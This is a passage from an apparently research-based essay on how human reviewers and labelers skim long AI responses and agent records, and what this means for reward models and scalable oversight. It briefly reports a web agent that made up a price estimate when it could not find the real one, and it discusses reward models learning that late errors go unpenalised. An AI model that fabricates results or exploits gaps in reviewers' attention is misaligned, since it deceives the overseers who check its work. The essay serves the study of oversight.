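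A preference label also leaves out how strongly the labeler feels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses preference learning when people's choices depend on something the data do not record. Ordinary methods then give too little weight to a minority who care a great deal. Preference data also usually do not record whether a labeler looked at an error, so the only labeler to spot a dangerous dose gets one vote, the same as someone who guessed. Graded answers like those in NVIDIA's project can recover some of this information.

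A project also can't easily correct for selective reading by estimating how careful each labeler is. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes each labeler's commitment with a number, from 0 for random answers to 1 for the ideal. A single number poorly describes a labeler who reads the first half of every response carefully and skips the second.

### Whether the reward model fills in what labelers skipped

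The calculation so far assumes that the reward model learns a separate penalty for each passage. It might instead learn from errors in well-read passages that people dislike false dates, and apply the same penalty everywhere. This would only partly restore the penalty for errors in little-read passages. If half the wrong dates are in places that 90% of labelers look at and half in places that 40% look at, the correct reply wins about 69.5% of the time overall. A reward model that ignores position would then learn a gap of 0.82 for all wrong dates, which is larger than the 0.49 it would learn separately for the little-read places but smaller than the 1.21 for the well-read ones.

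There is reason to expect some carry-over. *DC-W2S* (2026) cites earlier research in which strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperformed the supervisor by drawing on what they had already learned. A reward model that has learned when the canal opened might similarly infer that labelers were trying to reward correct dates. But it could also learn, just as accurately, that labelers don't penalise wrong dates near the end of a response.

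Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Long-form RewardBench*, planting errors at different positions in responses of different lengths. They compared a classifier, which outputs a score directly, with a generative model, which writes out its judgment. The classifier caught late errors better than early ones, and response length made little difference to its performance. The generative model did worse when the error was in the middle or the response was long.

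The classifier result is mildly reassuring, since a reward model trained on preference labels doesn't have to neglect the end of a response as people do. But the test doesn't establish that a penalty learned from errors labelers noticed carries over to errors in parts they didn't read, because nobody recorded where the labelers behind the training data had looked, and many of today's preference labels come from AI models. The test also shows only whether the model picked the better response, not how heavily it penalized the error. The penalty may carry over less to errors that take reasoning to find, since classifiers scored only around 70% on mathematical reasoning in the main benchmark, while the best generative model scored 90%.

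A team could directly measure carry-over from labelers to the reward model by planting the same errors early and late in responses, recording which ones labelers look at, training a reward model on the labelers' choices, and testing it on new errors in both positions. No published study appears to have done this.

### Why more of a long piece of work goes unread

Suppose that a reviewer has ten minutes, reads 250 words a minute and notices 60% of the errors they look at. If errors are scattered at random and nothing draws the eye to them, the results depend heavily on length:

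| Length of the work | Share read | Errors noticed | Share of misses never looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 words | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 10,000 words | 25% | 15% | 88% |
| 100,000 words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 99% |

Real reviewers should do better than this, because they spend more time on longer work and can go straight to the riskiest parts. But to keep reading the same share of the work, they would have to increase their time in proportion to its length, from ten minutes for 2,500 words to almost seven hours for 100,000.

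The table is an inference. Researchers have found that labelers neglect the later parts of responses a few hundred words long, and that radiologists looked at a smaller share of nodules in CT scans than in X-rays. Nobody seems to have measured how the unread share changes with the length of AI reports or agent records. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

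Projects sometimes tell evaluators that they need not read everything. Some legal tasks in JudgmentBench came with reference documents of more than 100 pages. Yang and colleagues told the lawyers to "feel free to skim or search" them, and said that most evaluations did not require a complete reading. This permission covered the reference documents, not the AI's answers, and it is sensible because a lawyer can often search a contract for the relevant clause. But if the lawyer overlooks a clause that the AI also missed, the answer will seem complete.

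The lawyers may have skimmed the answers too. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. In half of the comparisons, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, and reading the extra words alone would take more than two minutes at ordinary speed. But each answer appeared in two comparisons, so some lawyers would already have read it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, produce far more material than this. *Transect* (2026) warns that records of their work are becoming longer, more complex and more parallel, which makes it harder to tell what an agent did. Yet people still do much of the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

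### How people check an agent's work

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without checking it carefully. People checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well before. One described asking an agent to build something, testing a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Some chose to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had checked too little, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

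The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28 (39%).

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
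|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code probably wouldn't have. Most people did some checking, but often the wrong kind. In five cases they had evidence of the defect in front of them and didn't recognise it, like a radiologist who looks at a nodule and dismisses it.

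Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Their reports of effort were more accurate. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they caught. A visible failure may have made participants briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

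Smart glasses recorded participants' gaze, but general measures such as fixations per minute did not reliably distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report whether participants looked at the faulty lines, so the missed defects can't be sorted into search, recognition and decision errors.

People also miss errors in agents' work on the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had made up an estimate of the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed. In the second study, participants sometimes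 didn't open all the screenshots that supported a claim.

### What an approval should record

No one can tell from a bare approval which parts of the work the reviewer examined. This matters for scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check unaided. An approval of long work should therefore come with a record of what the reviewer inspected, so that the next person can see what is left to check. For the program that ignored refunds, the record might read: "I read the requirements and the whole function. I ran the supplied tests and one cancelled charge. I did not test refunds."

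Software can log which files and screenshots a reviewer opened, which searches they made and which tests they ran. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the tests deserve the most attention, because what people tested explained their success much better than their eye movements did. For a written report, the equivalent would be a list of the claims the reviewer compared with a source. Such a record is better evidence of what a reviewer left out than of whether they understood what they opened.

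A reviewer who can read only a small part of a report can choose some passages at random. If they check 60 random passages and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the passages contain an error they would recognise. They could not conclude this from passages they had picked themselves. A random sample can still miss a single disastrous mistake, so it should supplement a search of the riskiest parts.

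*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed 29.6%. If reviewers skip part of what they are supposed to review, the same amount of review will achieve less than these figures suggest.

Methods that direct a reviewer's attention should be tested on errors outside the parts they point to. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the display and 271 without it, but overall accuracy did not differ meaningfully (77% with the display and 73% without it). When participants wrongly approved an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of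 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. Many checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, when the error was elsewhere. The study was small, but a team that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the display a clear success.

When several people split up a long report, they can miss contradictions between its parts. If ten people each read a tenth, together they read every word, but there is only about a 10% chance that the same person reads both of two contradictory statements placed at random. A fair test of this method, or of an AI critic's highlights, would score errors inside and outside the assigned or highlighted parts separately. It would also add some errors that span two parts.

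### The case for tests over close reading

Some people would argue that developers should check whether the work succeeds instead of focusing on whether labelers read it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish preference labels from rewards that track correctness directly, such as unit tests or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Where such a check exists and covers the requirements, a model isn't rewarded for an error just because a labeler didn't scroll down to it.

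The coding experiment gives this view some support. Participants fixed 28 silent defects, 26 of them after a check aimed at a specific risk and at most two from simply reading the code. Imperfect automated checks can still be useful for training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with a model's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models were less robust and learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones.

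How a project organises its checks may also matter more than how closely anyone reads. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social science research. With no human checks, 72% of the runs had a critical failure. This fell to 16% when fixed code handled the data and statistics and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final result. A further experiment suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each helped. The researchers did not measure how long the approvers spent or what they read, so the study does not show whether the approvals depended on close reading.

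But a test catches only what its author thought to test. Every silent defect in the coding experiment passed the supplied tests. To write a test that exposed the missing refunds, somebody had to read the requirements and notice that no existing test checked for refunds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release can't cover them all. It argues that reviewing the final output isn't enough either, and that people need to supervise agents while the agents work.

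For code with clear requirements, the case for tests is strong, and reviewers should probably spend more time on the requirements and the tests than on reading every line. The case for tests is much weaker for a legal memo or a research report, where no program can check whether the argument is sound or whether something important is missing. Developers use preference labels largely because much of what they want from a model is work of this kind, and for it they still depend on somebody reading the part that is wrong.
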